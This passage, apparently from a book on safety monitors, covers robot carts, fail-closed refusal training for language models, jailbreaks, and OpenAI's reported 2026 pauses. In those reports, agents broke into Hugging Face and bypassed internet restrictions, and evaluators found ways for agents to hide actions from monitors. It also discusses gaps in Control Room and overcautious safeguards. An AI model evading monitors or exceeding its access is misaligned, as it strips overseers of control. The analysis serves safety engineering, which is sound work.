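In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in a driving simulator. Their controller was a neural network that turned camera images into driving commands, and they saved it at five stages of training. The monitor used a laser scanner and code without machine learning, and it could trigger emergency braking. Each saved version drove 2,400 trips, which varied in route and in the number of cars and pedestrians. When a trip ended in a crash, they replayed it with the monitor switched on for the last two seconds.

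In the lightest traffic, the monitor's coverage fell from 0.76 with the first controller to 0.57 with the last, although the monitor itself had not changed. The effect on the whole vehicle was worst with twice the usual number of cars. The table compares the second and fifth controllers, the two safest when driving alone.

| Measure, with twice as many cars | Second controller | Fifth controller |
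|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage of the monitor | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth controller crashed 26 per cent less often than the second without the monitor but 18 per cent more often with it, because the monitor could correct fewer of the mistakes the fifth still made. A milder form of this reversal appeared in all four traffic conditions. An engineer who measured the monitor's coverage with the second controller and assumed that it still held for the fifth would have underestimated the average accident rate by 39 per cent.

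These figures do not describe any real car, since the vehicle tested was far from finished and crashed every few kilometres. Terrosi and colleagues claim only to have proved that the effect can exist. The replays also left out any crashes the monitor might have caused by braking unnecessarily. Over the whole course of training, the vehicle did become safer, from the first controller to the fifth, in all four conditions, and every controller was safer with the monitor than without it.

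The study shows that a previously tested monitor can become less effective as the controller changes, so engineers who retrain a controller have to test the pair again. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether the decline would be steeper if engineers used the monitor's alerts to train the controller. That seems likely, because the controller would then learn to avoid the situations that the monitor can detect.

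### Safety without a separate unit

A designer might draw the opposite conclusion and build safety into every part of the controller instead of using a separate monitor. The main argument for this is that a separate monitor is easy to remove. If someone wires around the cart's monitor, the cart can still read its map, find its bins and drive at full speed, but without the monitor's protection.

A separate unit that ranks actions, instead of only blocking them, could also do harm if it went wrong. Suppose a unit scored each of the cart's routes by the number of people on it, and the planner chose the route with the lowest score. If a programmer reversed the sign by mistake, the cart would choose the busiest aisles. If caution about people were built into the map and into how the cart chose its route and speed, no single change could remove or reverse it. Some researchers go further and try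 to build models that lose their abilities when someone tampers with them.

Safety that is spread across a system, however, is hard to verify. Without a small monitor to focus the proof on, every part that contributes to safety has to be correct, and that may be the whole program. Testing is a poor substitute for proof here. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Any change to the code invalidates that evidence, so in principle the miles would have to be driven again after each update.

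The driving simulations weaken the case for a separate monitor but don't defeat it. When the controller changes, the monitor's measured coverage no longer applies, and neither do earlier road test results. But a proof that the monitor follows its own rule stays valid until someone changes the monitor.

### Refusal in language models

Language models are a widely used example of safety without a separate monitor. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and the same network produces both the refusals and the answers. Attackers use jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make the model answer anyway.

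Spreading a safety function over several places does not make it redundant if those places depend on one another. Earlier researchers had found that refusal involves several features inside the network. But in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that disabling a single feature was enough to make each of the four models they tested this way comply with most harmful requests. Six kinds of jailbreak all weakened that feature. Coalson and Hong call refusal fail-open because the harmful answer goes through when one part of it fails.

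Their remedy is to train the model in ten rounds. In each round, the model has to learn to refuse without relying on any of the refusal mechanisms it acquired before. Training on harmless prompts at the same time keeps it from refusing everything.

They tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). With their training method, an average of 1.6 per cent of attacks succeeded across the models and six kinds of attack. Their results for the original models average about 28 per cent, and the averages for four rival training methods ranged from 2.1 to 11.1 per cent.

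On harmless prompts, the retrained models complied 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 to 77.8 per cent for the rival methods. The original models had complied about 95 per cent of the time, so the training roughly doubled the rate of false stops. Most of that increase came from a small set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, on which compliance fell from about 92 to 80 per cent. The voting formulas would suggest an increase, since a model that refuses when any one of several mechanisms responds is like a cart that stops when any one of its monitors signals.

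Coalson and Hong tested whether the mechanisms were independent by disabling all ten that the training had identified in one model. The model still answered only 1 per cent of harmful requests. A comparison model, which had been free to reuse its earlier mechanisms during training, answered 97 per cent. This is their strongest evidence because it tests the redundancy directly. However, five of the ten mechanisms were hardly active when the model read harmful prompts, and Coalson and Hong do not know exactly how the model refuses once the others are disabled.

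The name "fail-closed" fits this design only loosely, because when some of their refusal mechanisms fail, the retrained models still distinguish most harmful requests from harmless ones instead of blocking everything. Gärtner would call this masking the fault. Masking is better than blocking everything, but it lasts only while enough of the mechanisms still work.

The tests have several limits:

- The lead over the best rival method, 1.6 against 2.1 per cent, falls just short of statistical significance.
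- Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and such judges make mistakes.
- All five models are small by current standards, and none has the training in step-by-step reasoning that newer models receive. Coalson and Hong warn that the method may not carry over directly.
- The average hides weak spots. One kind of attack still succeeded 21.5 per cent of the time against one of the models.
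- Attackers with more access or more patience did better. When they could write the opening of the model's answer themselves, they succeeded against one model more than 80 per cent of the time. When they could try thousands of variations of each prompt, they succeeded 12 to 14 per cent of the time against the two models tested.

All ten rounds of the experiment also used the same collection of 5,000 harmful prompts. If a kind of harm is missing from that collection, every mechanism may fail to detect it, much as two scanners built to the same specification both fail to detect the person leaning out above the floor.

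A designer can use both approaches. The cart's controller slows down for people, and its monitor cuts the drive when the controller fails to. Similarly, a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests and put a separate filter behind it. The filter's value depends on how well it catches the harmful requests that the model wrongly answers. A filter that catches 90 per cent of all harmful requests may catch a much smaller share of these, particularly if it learned from the same examples as the model, so developers should measure how many of these it catches separately.

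## What the machine should lose when its monitor is out

However well a designer separates the monitor from the controller, the monitor will sometimes be out of service. It may be waiting for a spare part, or a technician may have switched it off to trace a fault. The owner can leave the machine standing until the repair or run it as if nothing had happened, but there is a wide range in between. Degraded operation is what the machine may still do while its monitor is out, and it has four settings:

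- which functions the machine keeps
- how far to cut its speed, or its authority, meaning what it may do without asking
- how long the arrangement may last
- who may approve it

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots that use AI, gives examples of what a robot might lose. It could move more slowly, stay in a smaller area, give up any skill that needs the failed sensor, or do only low-risk tasks under constant supervision. The survey says this degraded mode must have its own explicit boundary and should not count as normal operation with poorer performance. This is sound advice because the normal limits assume a working monitor. If the warehouse staff only know to watch the cart while its monitor is dead, the cart has no degraded mode and is running at full speed without protection.

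If the machine does something dangerous F_D times per hour in degraded operation and stays in that mode for T hours, the outage adds about

F_D × T

missed dangers. Cutting functions and speed lowers F_D, and a deadline caps T. The approver has to judge whether to believe the value of F_D, which is usually a guess because the machine has spent so little time in this mode.

### Limits set before the fault

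General Design Criterion 23 of the American reactor rules, listed in GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety* as "Protection System Failure Modes", requires a protection system to fail into a safe state or another state that the designer has shown to be acceptable. The second option leaves room for degraded operation. A protection channel is one of the parallel sets of sensors and circuits that vote, and the plant's operating rules limit how long a channel may be out of service.

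Airlines have minimum equipment lists, which specify what equipment may be out of order when an aircraft departs and set deadlines for repairing it. As with the reactor rules, somebody sets the limits in advance. An engineer who had to invent a limit while passengers waited at the gate would be under pressure to find the fault acceptable.

Losing one channel also changes how the remaining ones vote. Suppose the cart has three monitors in a two-out-of-three arrangement and one is out for repair for 100 hours. The technician can wire its empty place to signal "stop" constantly, so that either of the other two can halt the cart. If the technician wires it to signal "clear", the other two must both signal "stop" to halt the cart. The table uses the invented figures from the voting formulas, with yearly tests.

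| Signal from the empty place | Remaining arrangement | Missed dangers in 100 hours | False stops in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | One-out-of-two | 0.000001 | 0.02 |
| Clear | Two-out-of-two | 0.00018 | 0.0002 |

If a missed danger does 1,000 units of harm, "stop" is the better choice as long as a false stop does less than about 9 units, and "clear" is better above that. With all three monitors working, two-out-of-three remained the best choice until a false stop did about 430 units of harm.

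### The cart at walking pace

A cart with a single monitor has no other channel. When the monitor fails, the permission design halts the cart, and somebody has to decide whether it may move again before the monitor is repaired. A sensible set of rules might look like this.

| Setting | Rule while the monitor is out |
|---|---|
| Functions | Low, stable loads only, in aisles that staff have closed to people |
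| Speed | 0.75 metres per second, with an attendant walking behind and holding a stop button |
| Time | Two hours per outage and ten hours a year |
| Approval | The shift supervisor for the two hours; a safety engineer for anything longer |

The speed comes from the stopping distance. The monitor reacts in 0.2 seconds, but an attendant may need 1.5 seconds to notice a person and press the button. At the cart's usual 1.5 metres per second, that lengthens the stopping distance from a little over 1.4 metres to nearly 3.4. At 0.75 metres per second, a slow walk, the total is

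0.75 × 1.5 + 0.75² / 2 = 1.125 + 0.281 ≈ 1.4 metres

The cart has to run at half its normal speed to make up for the attendant's slower reaction. Even then, the attendant is a poor replacement for the monitor because attention wanders, so the aisles also have to be empty. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly leaves fast physical hazards to automatic protection, because people respond too slowly to many collisions.

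The two-hour limit seems harder to justify at first. With a working monitor, the cart should miss 0.000002 dangers per hour, or about 0.0175 a year. Suppose the closed aisles and slow pace cut the controller's dangerous actions to a twentieth of their usual rate, or 0.000005 per hour. Two hours in this mode would add 0.00001 missed dangers, and even 100 hours would add only 0.0005, so the owner might as well let the cart run until the spare part arrives.

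But the reduction to a twentieth depends on people following the restrictions. Someone may take a short cut through the closed aisle, or the attendant may leave to answer a telephone. If every restriction fails, the rate returns to 0.0001 missed dangers per hour. Two hours at that rate add 0.0002, roughly 1 per cent of a normal year's total, while 100 hours add 0.01, more than half of it. The time limit keeps the added risk small even if nobody follows the other rules.

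The yearly limit guards against short outages that nobody adds up, as happened with the sticking gauge at Buncefield. If the cart's monitor failed every day and the supervisor approved two hours each time, the cart could spend 730 hours a year in degraded operation. If the restrictions had no effect, those hours would add 0.073 missed dangers, about four times the normal total, while ten hours would add 0.001.

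Equipment can enforce some of these rules better than people can. A governor in the motor drive can cap the speed, and a timer can cut the power after two hours. Neither should depend on the controller, because nothing is checking the controller while the monitor is out. The approval rule exists because the supervisor answers for late deliveries and so has a reason to keep the cart moving. The other settings keep the harm small for a short period, but someone without that interest should decide whether to extend it.

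A repair shouldn't restore full speed automatically, either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* would let a robot resume only after the problem is resolved and someone has renewed its authority, and would limit how often it can try to recover by itself. For the cart, this means a proof test before the governor comes off, because a monitor that has crashed and restarted may look healthy and then crash again ten minutes later.

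These rules assume that the cart can wait where it stopped. A robot supporting a person cannot do that, so its degraded mode must still let it set the person down.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

For an AI model, the settings are which tools it may use, what it can reach, for how long, and who decides. OpenAI restricted its own models in this way several times in 2026. Most of the evidence comes from the company's own accounts, which describe what it did in some detail but give few measurements.

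OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on a single problem for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed. Many safety controls were working but checked only one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would approve. OpenAI stopped internal use, built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, and then restored limited access.

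Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on its machine, but it timed out. That is arguably not a good reason to rate it as low severity. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access returned, which is encouraging but covers a short time and few users.

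After this monitor pauses a session, the user reviews the session and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The user knows the task, so they can often recognise a false alarm quickly. But they also want the work finished, which puts them in the same position as the supervisor with late deliveries.

The next restriction followed an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could access the internet. It soon provided a more limited, more secure way to run code. Then it reviewed training runs, evaluations and other research jobs one by one, and let each resume when it met the new requirements. For the most sensitive models,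 it prioritized safety and alignment work.

That is degraded operation in much the same sense as the cart's. OpenAI chose which jobs to restore by what each could reach and how useful it was for safety, instead of restoring them all at once. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the latest models it intended to release.

According to the same document, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, since an unresolved alarm leads to a stop, but its weakness is that it relies on people to pause the activity.

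On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. According to the company's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the expected automatic stop never came, and this left people unsure whether the run ought to have stopped. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The monitor had detected the problem, so the failure occurred between detection and the veto.

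OpenAI abandoned that run for good. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own defences to find weaknesses). A pause that ends when a condition is met is safer than one that ends on a set date, because the date may come before anyone has fixed the fault. However, this protection depends on how strictly someone judges whether the condition has been met, and here OpenAI made that judgement itself.

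Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, some of which let them reach the internet, and the company fixed these before restarting. It also improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down runs. The discovery of these weaknesses is some evidence that the pause was more than a formality.

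The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches when they published their findings on 22 October.

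OpenAI brought the models back without internet access. By November, this emergency restriction had become the normal limit. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published that month, calls training without live internet access the responsible approach, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. The document also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, and says that OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

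### Who may let a training run continue

While the September pause was still in force, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run may continue. The company hopes these documents will eventually amount to safety cases like those in the nuclear and aviation industries, but concedes that matching their rigor will be hard.

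A Chinese press report, Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review in more detail. After the team responsible for a run has written its safety case, a member of another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. This rule is stricter than a majority vote and, as with one-out-of-two monitors, probably means more false stops. However, all the reviewers work for the company that wants the model, so they share an interest in letting the run go ahead.

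The guidelines also require a plan for pausing every affected run at once if a new finding, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case. A monitor outage ought to trigger that plan, because the September safety case had assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to reach the internet, and that assumption is false while the monitor is down. On this reading, affected runs should pause when the monitor fails rather than continue in a reduced mode. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to models already in use inside or outside the company.

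Bu also describes a rule under which a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. This protects against alerts that arrive when nobody is there to see them. It might not have helped in September, when a reviewer acknowledged the alert and the run continued for another two and a half hours. The August rule is better here because it depends on whether staff have shown the alarm to be false. An automatic pause that applies unless staff have shown this would combine the strengths of both rules.

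*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November that makes stopping a run less dependent on people. Each research job gets an identity number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. To stop a job, a monitor sends Control Room a termination request, and the job gets no further output. The check takes place outside the job's own code, so that code cannot keep the job going.

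If Control Room goes down, the software refuses every request. This permission design suits research because most experiments can wait. The Insider's Russian-language report, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, adds that this fail-closed mode at first covered only research on frontier models, with the rest to follow within days.

A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores recent permissions instead of checking each time. Until then, a job may run on an old "allow" that Control Room has already withdrawn. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as saying it is working to eliminate the delay. The delay matters for an agent that can issue many commands in half a minute, but it is a great improvement on two and a half hours.

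The design as described has a less obvious gap. Control Room is fail-closed, but the monitor that is supposed to alert it follows the alarm design, so a job would keep its permission if its monitor crashed. OpenAI could close the gap by making each permission also depend on a regular signal from the job's monitor. Every monitor crash would then halt research, so degraded operation would be useful here. Jobs without tools might continue for, say, an hour, while those that can run code stop at once.

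### Degradation by construction

Rules about degraded operation work only if somebody applies them. A designer can instead build the machine so that it cannot do its full job without the monitor, whatever anyone decides. In the car that Mehmed and colleagues designed, for example, the controller cannot plan a path without the monitor's map.

The cart could work similarly. Suppose its only laser scanner belongs to the monitor, which passes the readings to the controller, and the controller needs them to locate the cart among the shelves. If a technician wires around the monitor to get the cart moving, the controller can no longer tell where the cart is. The designer might leave it wheel sensors that are good enough for crawling to a parking bay. The drawback is a larger M1, because the monitor and controller now share the scanner.

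Building this into a language model is harder, because there is no cable to route through the monitor. The aim is a model that loses its general ability when someone retrains it to remove its safeguards. (Fail-closed alignment has a different aim, which is to keep the refusals working after one of them fails.) A little calculus shows how it might be done. Retraining changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. Each step reduces the loss, a measure of the model's errors, on some set of examples. Let g_H be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and g_G the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. A retraining step of size η moves the weights by −η × g_H, and the loss on ordinary text changes by about

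−η × (g_G · g_H)

The product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. A training step that makes the model better at harmful requests then also makes it better at ordinary text. The designer therefore trains the model beforehand until the product is negative, so that each later step on the harmful examples makes the model worse at ordinary text.

If η is 0.01 and the product is −5, each step raises the ordinary loss by 0.05, so 20 steps raise it by 1 if the gradients stay the same. That would leave the model of little use, because with the usual measure of loss, an increase of 1 cuts the probability it gives to the correct next word, on a geometric average, to about 37 per cent of what it was.

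The formula describes one small step from the original weights, but the gradients change during retraining, so experiments are needed to show whether a large model still collapses after thousands of steps. If the original model is as good as it can be at ordinary text, g_G is zero and so is the product. The designer must then either give up some performance or rely on how the gradients change along the way, which the formula leaves out. Someone who mixes ordinary text into the retraining also brings the ordinary loss back down at each step, which may prevent the collapse.

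The method protects only against changes to the weights. Jailbreaking the model or switching off a separate filter does not change the weights, so the model keeps all its abilities.

### Small damage and total loss

One objection is that such a design turns a small fault into a large one. Most damage to safeguards is probably accidental. A company might retrain a model on its own customer letters, accidentally weaken a few refusals, and find that the model can no longer write letters. An ordinary model would have become slightly less safe but kept working.

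Whether that is a bad bargain depends on how often each kind of damage occurs. Let a be the number of accidents per year and h_a the harm when one of them destroys the model's abilities. Let d be the number of deliberate attempts per year to strip the safeguards, and h_d the harm that each would do if the model kept its abilities. Leaving aside the harm that accidentally weakened safeguards might do, the design is worthwhile if

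d × h_d > a × h_a

Suppose an accident happens once a year, a deliberate attempt happens once in 50 years, and h_d is 1,000. The left side is then 20. If the company keeps a clean copy of the model and can restore it in an hour, h_a may be 1, and the design is clearly worth having. If the model schedules ambulances and there is no substitute, h_a could easily be 100, and the company should choose something else. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of d, so the inequality is more useful for finding out what the decision depends on than for making it.

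A backup removes much of the objection for software, but it does little for a machine in the middle of a physical task. A robot that loses all its abilities while carrying a patient will drop the patient, and restoring the robot an hour later won't undo the harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires that, at the second-highest of its six proposed levels of trustworthiness, losing a planner, a learned model or a communications link must not disable the robot's local protection. A robot whose safeguards were tampered with could then lose its ability to fetch and carry but would keep its balance and grip.

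One might conclude that a partial loss is always better than a total one, but with language models I doubt that it is.

People can see that something is wrong with a cart when it drops to walking pace, but they may not notice for weeks that a language model has lost a tenth of its ability. The model still writes fluent sentences, but more of them are wrong. If damage to a model's safeguards is going to reduce its ability, the loss should be large enough for users to notice at once, and preferably the model should stop with an error message. The owner can then restore the clean copy and find out what caused the damage.

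## Attackers and operators who disable the monitor

The formulas for hidden failures assume that a monitor fails at a random time. The cart's controller does something dangerous only about once in 10,000 hours, so the monitor is rarely broken when it is needed. But an attacker can disable the monitor first and then do what it was there to prevent.

Let D be the number of dangerous actions per year that come from ordinary faults, and u the share of the time that the monitor is dead. Let A be the number of deliberate attempts per year, and q the chance that an attacker manages to disable the monitor. The number of dangerous actions per year that meet no monitor is then

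D × u + A × q

For the cart, D is 0.876 and u is 0.0088 with yearly tests, so ordinary faults contribute about 0.008. If someone attacks the cart once in ten years and succeeds half the time, attacks contribute 0.05, more than six times as much. Testing the monitor more often reduces u but does not change q.

An attacker who can crash a fail-open monitor can remove its protection. Crashing a fail-closed monitor doesn't enable the forbidden action, but it halts the machine, which may be all that a saboteur or an extortionist wants. They can also halt the machine without crashing the monitor by triggering a false stop, as anyone could do to the cart by hanging a sheet of plastic in the aisle.

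The choice is easy for the cart, because a halt usually does 1 unit of harm and a collision does 1,000, but it is much harder for a hospital firewall or a payment system.

### Certificates that pass when nobody answers

Web browsers are a clear example of fail-open design. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement from a company called a certificate authority. If a thief copies the site's secret key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but the browser has to find out that it was revoked. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, describes this difficulty in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. At the time, all the major desktop browsers asked the authority's server whether a certificate was still valid.

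A browser that asks a certificate authority's server whether a certificate has been revoked sometimes gets no answer. A post on ImperialViolet (2014) calls rejecting the certificate in that case hard-fail, and accepting it soft-fail. Browsers chose soft-fail because the server might be down, or the user might be on a network that blocks everything until they sign in. The sign-in page often has its own certificate, which the browser cannot check because the network is still blocking the authority's server. With hard-fail, the user could never get online.

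But an attacker who can intercept the traffic between a user and a website can usually block the browser's query to the authority too. Langley likened soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". They may work 99 per cent of the time, but the failures include the attacks. Successful checks also took nearly a second on average and revealed to the authority which sites people visited. Chrome's developers therefore planned to drop them.

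GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* argues the opposite. GRC's staff report that they had used Firefox's optional hard-fail setting since it first appeared, without a single problem. Their experience is some evidence that browser makers exaggerated the inconvenience, but only weak evidence about what would happen if everyone switched. Each authority's server would then become a target, and crashing one could make a great many websites unreachable.

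Chrome's replacement for online checks was a list of revoked certificates that Google would send to browsers through the existing update system, so that each browser could check it on the user's own machine. An attacker can defeat an online check by blocking it only during the attack, perhaps for ten minutes. Keeping a certificate off the browser's list is harder because the attacker has to block every update from the day of the revocation until the attack, which might be a month later.

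To keep the list small, Google meant to leave out revocations made for administrative reasons, which were the vast majority. A dangerous certificate whose revocation was wrongly labelled administrative would therefore pass. The change made the monitor harder to disable but also meant that it checked for fewer revocations.

### Safeguards that block harmless requests

The fail-closed half of the dilemma has appeared in language models, where a safeguard blocks requests that it classifies as harmful. Most research on attacking these safeguards has studied how to get harmful requests through. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) examined the reverse, in which an attacker makes the safeguard reject harmless requests, so that an ordinary user keeps getting refusals without knowing why.

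The attacker must be able to tamper with either the text that the user's software adds to each request or the data used to train the safeguard. The paper reports that the attacks were effective and hard to notice in a range of settings. All the experiments ran on local computers with public datasets, so they don't show how often the attacks would work against a commercial service. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) still presents this work as its example of denial of service through a safeguard.

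A user or administrator can find the added text by inspecting the software's configuration files, and then remove it. Suspecting the attack is harder, because a safeguard that refuses everything looks much like one that is merely too strict. Showing the user the exact text the safeguard received would help. The paper also urges developers to test safeguards for false stops, but a test that uses only ordinary harmless requests would miss the false stops an attacker can provoke.

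Removing the safeguard would not end denial of service either. The survey describes shopping agents that clicked a dead button forever because someone had trained them on corrupted data. The fault was in the controller, and no monitor was involved. There are usually several ways to halt a machine already, and a fail-closed monitor adds one more.

False stops can also lead to missed danger. Claude Code, for example, hands the decision to a person after three blocks in a row. If an attacker could trigger blocks at will, that person might get so many needless approval requests that they start approving everything.

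### Triton

In August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such a system is a set of separate controllers that monitor the process and shut it down when conditions become unsafe. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* calls Triton the first malware to target one directly.

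The security firm FireEye, quoted in CircleID's *Triton cyberattack causes disruption to critical infrastructure* (2017), said the attacker gained remote access to an engineering workstation and used it to try to reprogram the safety controllers. Some controllers then entered a failed safe state and automatically shut down the process. The owner investigated the shutdown and found the malware.

Automation World and *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) report that the controllers started a safe shutdown of the plant when the application code in their redundant units failed validation. The check responded to a fault in the monitor, regardless of the state of the process. With a fail-open design, the plant would have kept running while an intruder rewrote its safety software, and nobody would have had a reason to investigate.

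The owner lost production in the shutdown, but the shutdown exposed a hidden failure. It would be unwise to count on this happening again, because a validation check catches only the changes that fail it. If the altered code had passed, the controllers might have appeared to work normally until the plant needed them.

A better defence would have kept the attacker away from the safety controllers. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* reports that the attacker got in through the system that ran the plant, which was "in some manner integrated" with the safety system. Such a link lets engineers see everything from one desk, but it also lets an intruder in the plant's control system reach the monitor. Sizewell B's hard-wired protection system does not have this weakness because it contains no program to change.

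### Three demands on a monitor under attack

Computer security has dealt with deliberate attackers for over fifty years. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that no existing system was fit for this, because designers had assumed that any violation would be an accident. Their controls could limit the damage from mistakes but could not stop a user who wrote programs to get around them.

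The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to access data. It must meet three requirements, which apply equally to the cart.

| Demand | What it means for the cart | A monitor that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | The motor gets power only through the monitor's relay | A Claude Code hook whose pattern leaves out some tools |
| Tamper-proof | Nobody can change the monitor's program through the controller or the network | The Saudi plant's controllers, which an intruder could reach from a workstation |
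| Small enough to verify | The program only compares a distance with a limit | A language model that judges another model's actions |

The third demand matters more against attackers than against accidents. A random fault is unlikely to hit the one weak point in a large program, but an attacker may spend months looking for it. The Air Force had "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into its systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson added that a failed attempt would have proved little, since another team might have found a flaw that the first one missed. He also doubted that anyone could make an insecure system secure by adding controls afterwards, so a plant that connects its safety controllers before considering intruders may be unable to secure them later.

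All three requirements protect against a monitor that lets through something it should block. They do little to prevent it from blocking too much, which mattered less to an air force worried about spies.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "fail-safe defaults" among its design principles, meaning that a system should refuse any access that nobody has explicitly allowed. If a building keeps a list of people who may enter and a clerk forgets to add a new employee, the employee complains and somebody soon corrects the list. If the building instead keeps a list of banned people and the clerk forgets to add a dismissed employee, nobody complains, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

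The name is misleading where refusal itself does harm, as when a doctor cannot open a patient's record in an emergency.

Another of their principles, "psychological acceptability", is that protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. If it is too hard to use, staff may disable the monitor themselves, just as an attacker would.

### How often operators defeat machine guards

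Many factory machines have a switch on the guard door that stops the machine when somebody opens the door. The switch and its circuit are a monitor with a veto, and they usually fail closed. An operator who wedges the switch or wires around it makes the monitor fail open.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, studied how common tampering with machine safeguards was in German industry, mainly metalworking. *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, a more recent survey on the same question by the German accident insurers' association DGUV, drew respondents from a wider range of industries.

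| | 2006 study | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940 | 839 |
| Estimated share defeated | Nearly 37% of guards | 27.2% of machines |
| Temporary and permanent | Combined | 17.2% temporary, 10% permanent |
| Tolerance by managers | In about a third of firms | 50.8% knew of a case that a manager knew about |

Both shares are estimates rather than counts, made by people who know the factories, mostly safety specialists. In the 2006 study, the firms' own safety specialists put the figure lower, at just under a third. The later survey recruited some respondents through trade fairs and social media, which probably attracted people interested in the subject.

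A decline in defeated guards seems likely, although the earlier figure of 37 per cent is a share of guards and the later 27.2 per cent is a share of machines with at least one defeated guard. If machines have similar numbers of guards, the share of guards defeated cannot be higher than the share of machines affected, so the later figure implies that at most about 27 per cent of guards were defeated. Most respondents to the later survey also thought the practice had become less common over ten years.

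The harm is harder to estimate because, as Apfeld and colleagues found, the insurers' accident statistics did not record whether a guard had been defeated. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from defeated guards, some of them fatal, but any such figure needs caution.

Even a small share of permanent bypasses can outweigh everything else in the calculations for the cart. If one cart in ten runs with its monitor permanently bypassed, the fleet's average rate of missed dangers rises from 0.000002 to about 0.000012 per hour, six times as high. No extra scanner or monthly test would make up for that. Light barriers get in the way less than movable guards, and both surveys found that operators defeat them and similar devices much less often, so one in ten may be too pessimistic for a cart.

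### Why they do it

The German surveys point to pressure to work faster, rather than false stops, as a reason for disabling guards. When Apfeld and colleagues asked an open question about reasons in 2006, 43 per cent of the answers concerned saving time, working under time pressure or raising output. In most of these cases the guard was probably working as designed. It stopped the machine because the door was open, and the operator needed the door open to do the job. G-VATL's crew, by contrast, had seen a great many false warnings.

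The later survey supports this reading. Respondents said people most often defeat guards for fault-finding, followed by setting up and repair. All three tasks usually require someone to watch the machine move at close range. According to DGUV, some maintenance was impossible with the guard in place. A guard that makes such work difficult feels like harassment, Hofmann writes in *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (2022), and creates a strong incentive to get round it.

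A stop that is correct under the monitor's rule can still drive people to bypass the monitor. The designer therefore needs to know how often the monitor prevents necessary work, through correct stops as well as false ones.

In firms where managers had tolerated at least one defeated guard, respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines had defeated guards, compared with 22.9 per cent in firms where managers had tolerated none. Accidents caused by defeated guards had occurred in 36.8 per cent of the first group and 17.9 per cent of the second. These are correlations, and they may arise partly because managers with awkward machines have more defeated guards to tolerate. One in five respondents had seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat a guard, typically while installing the machine.

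### The Uber test car

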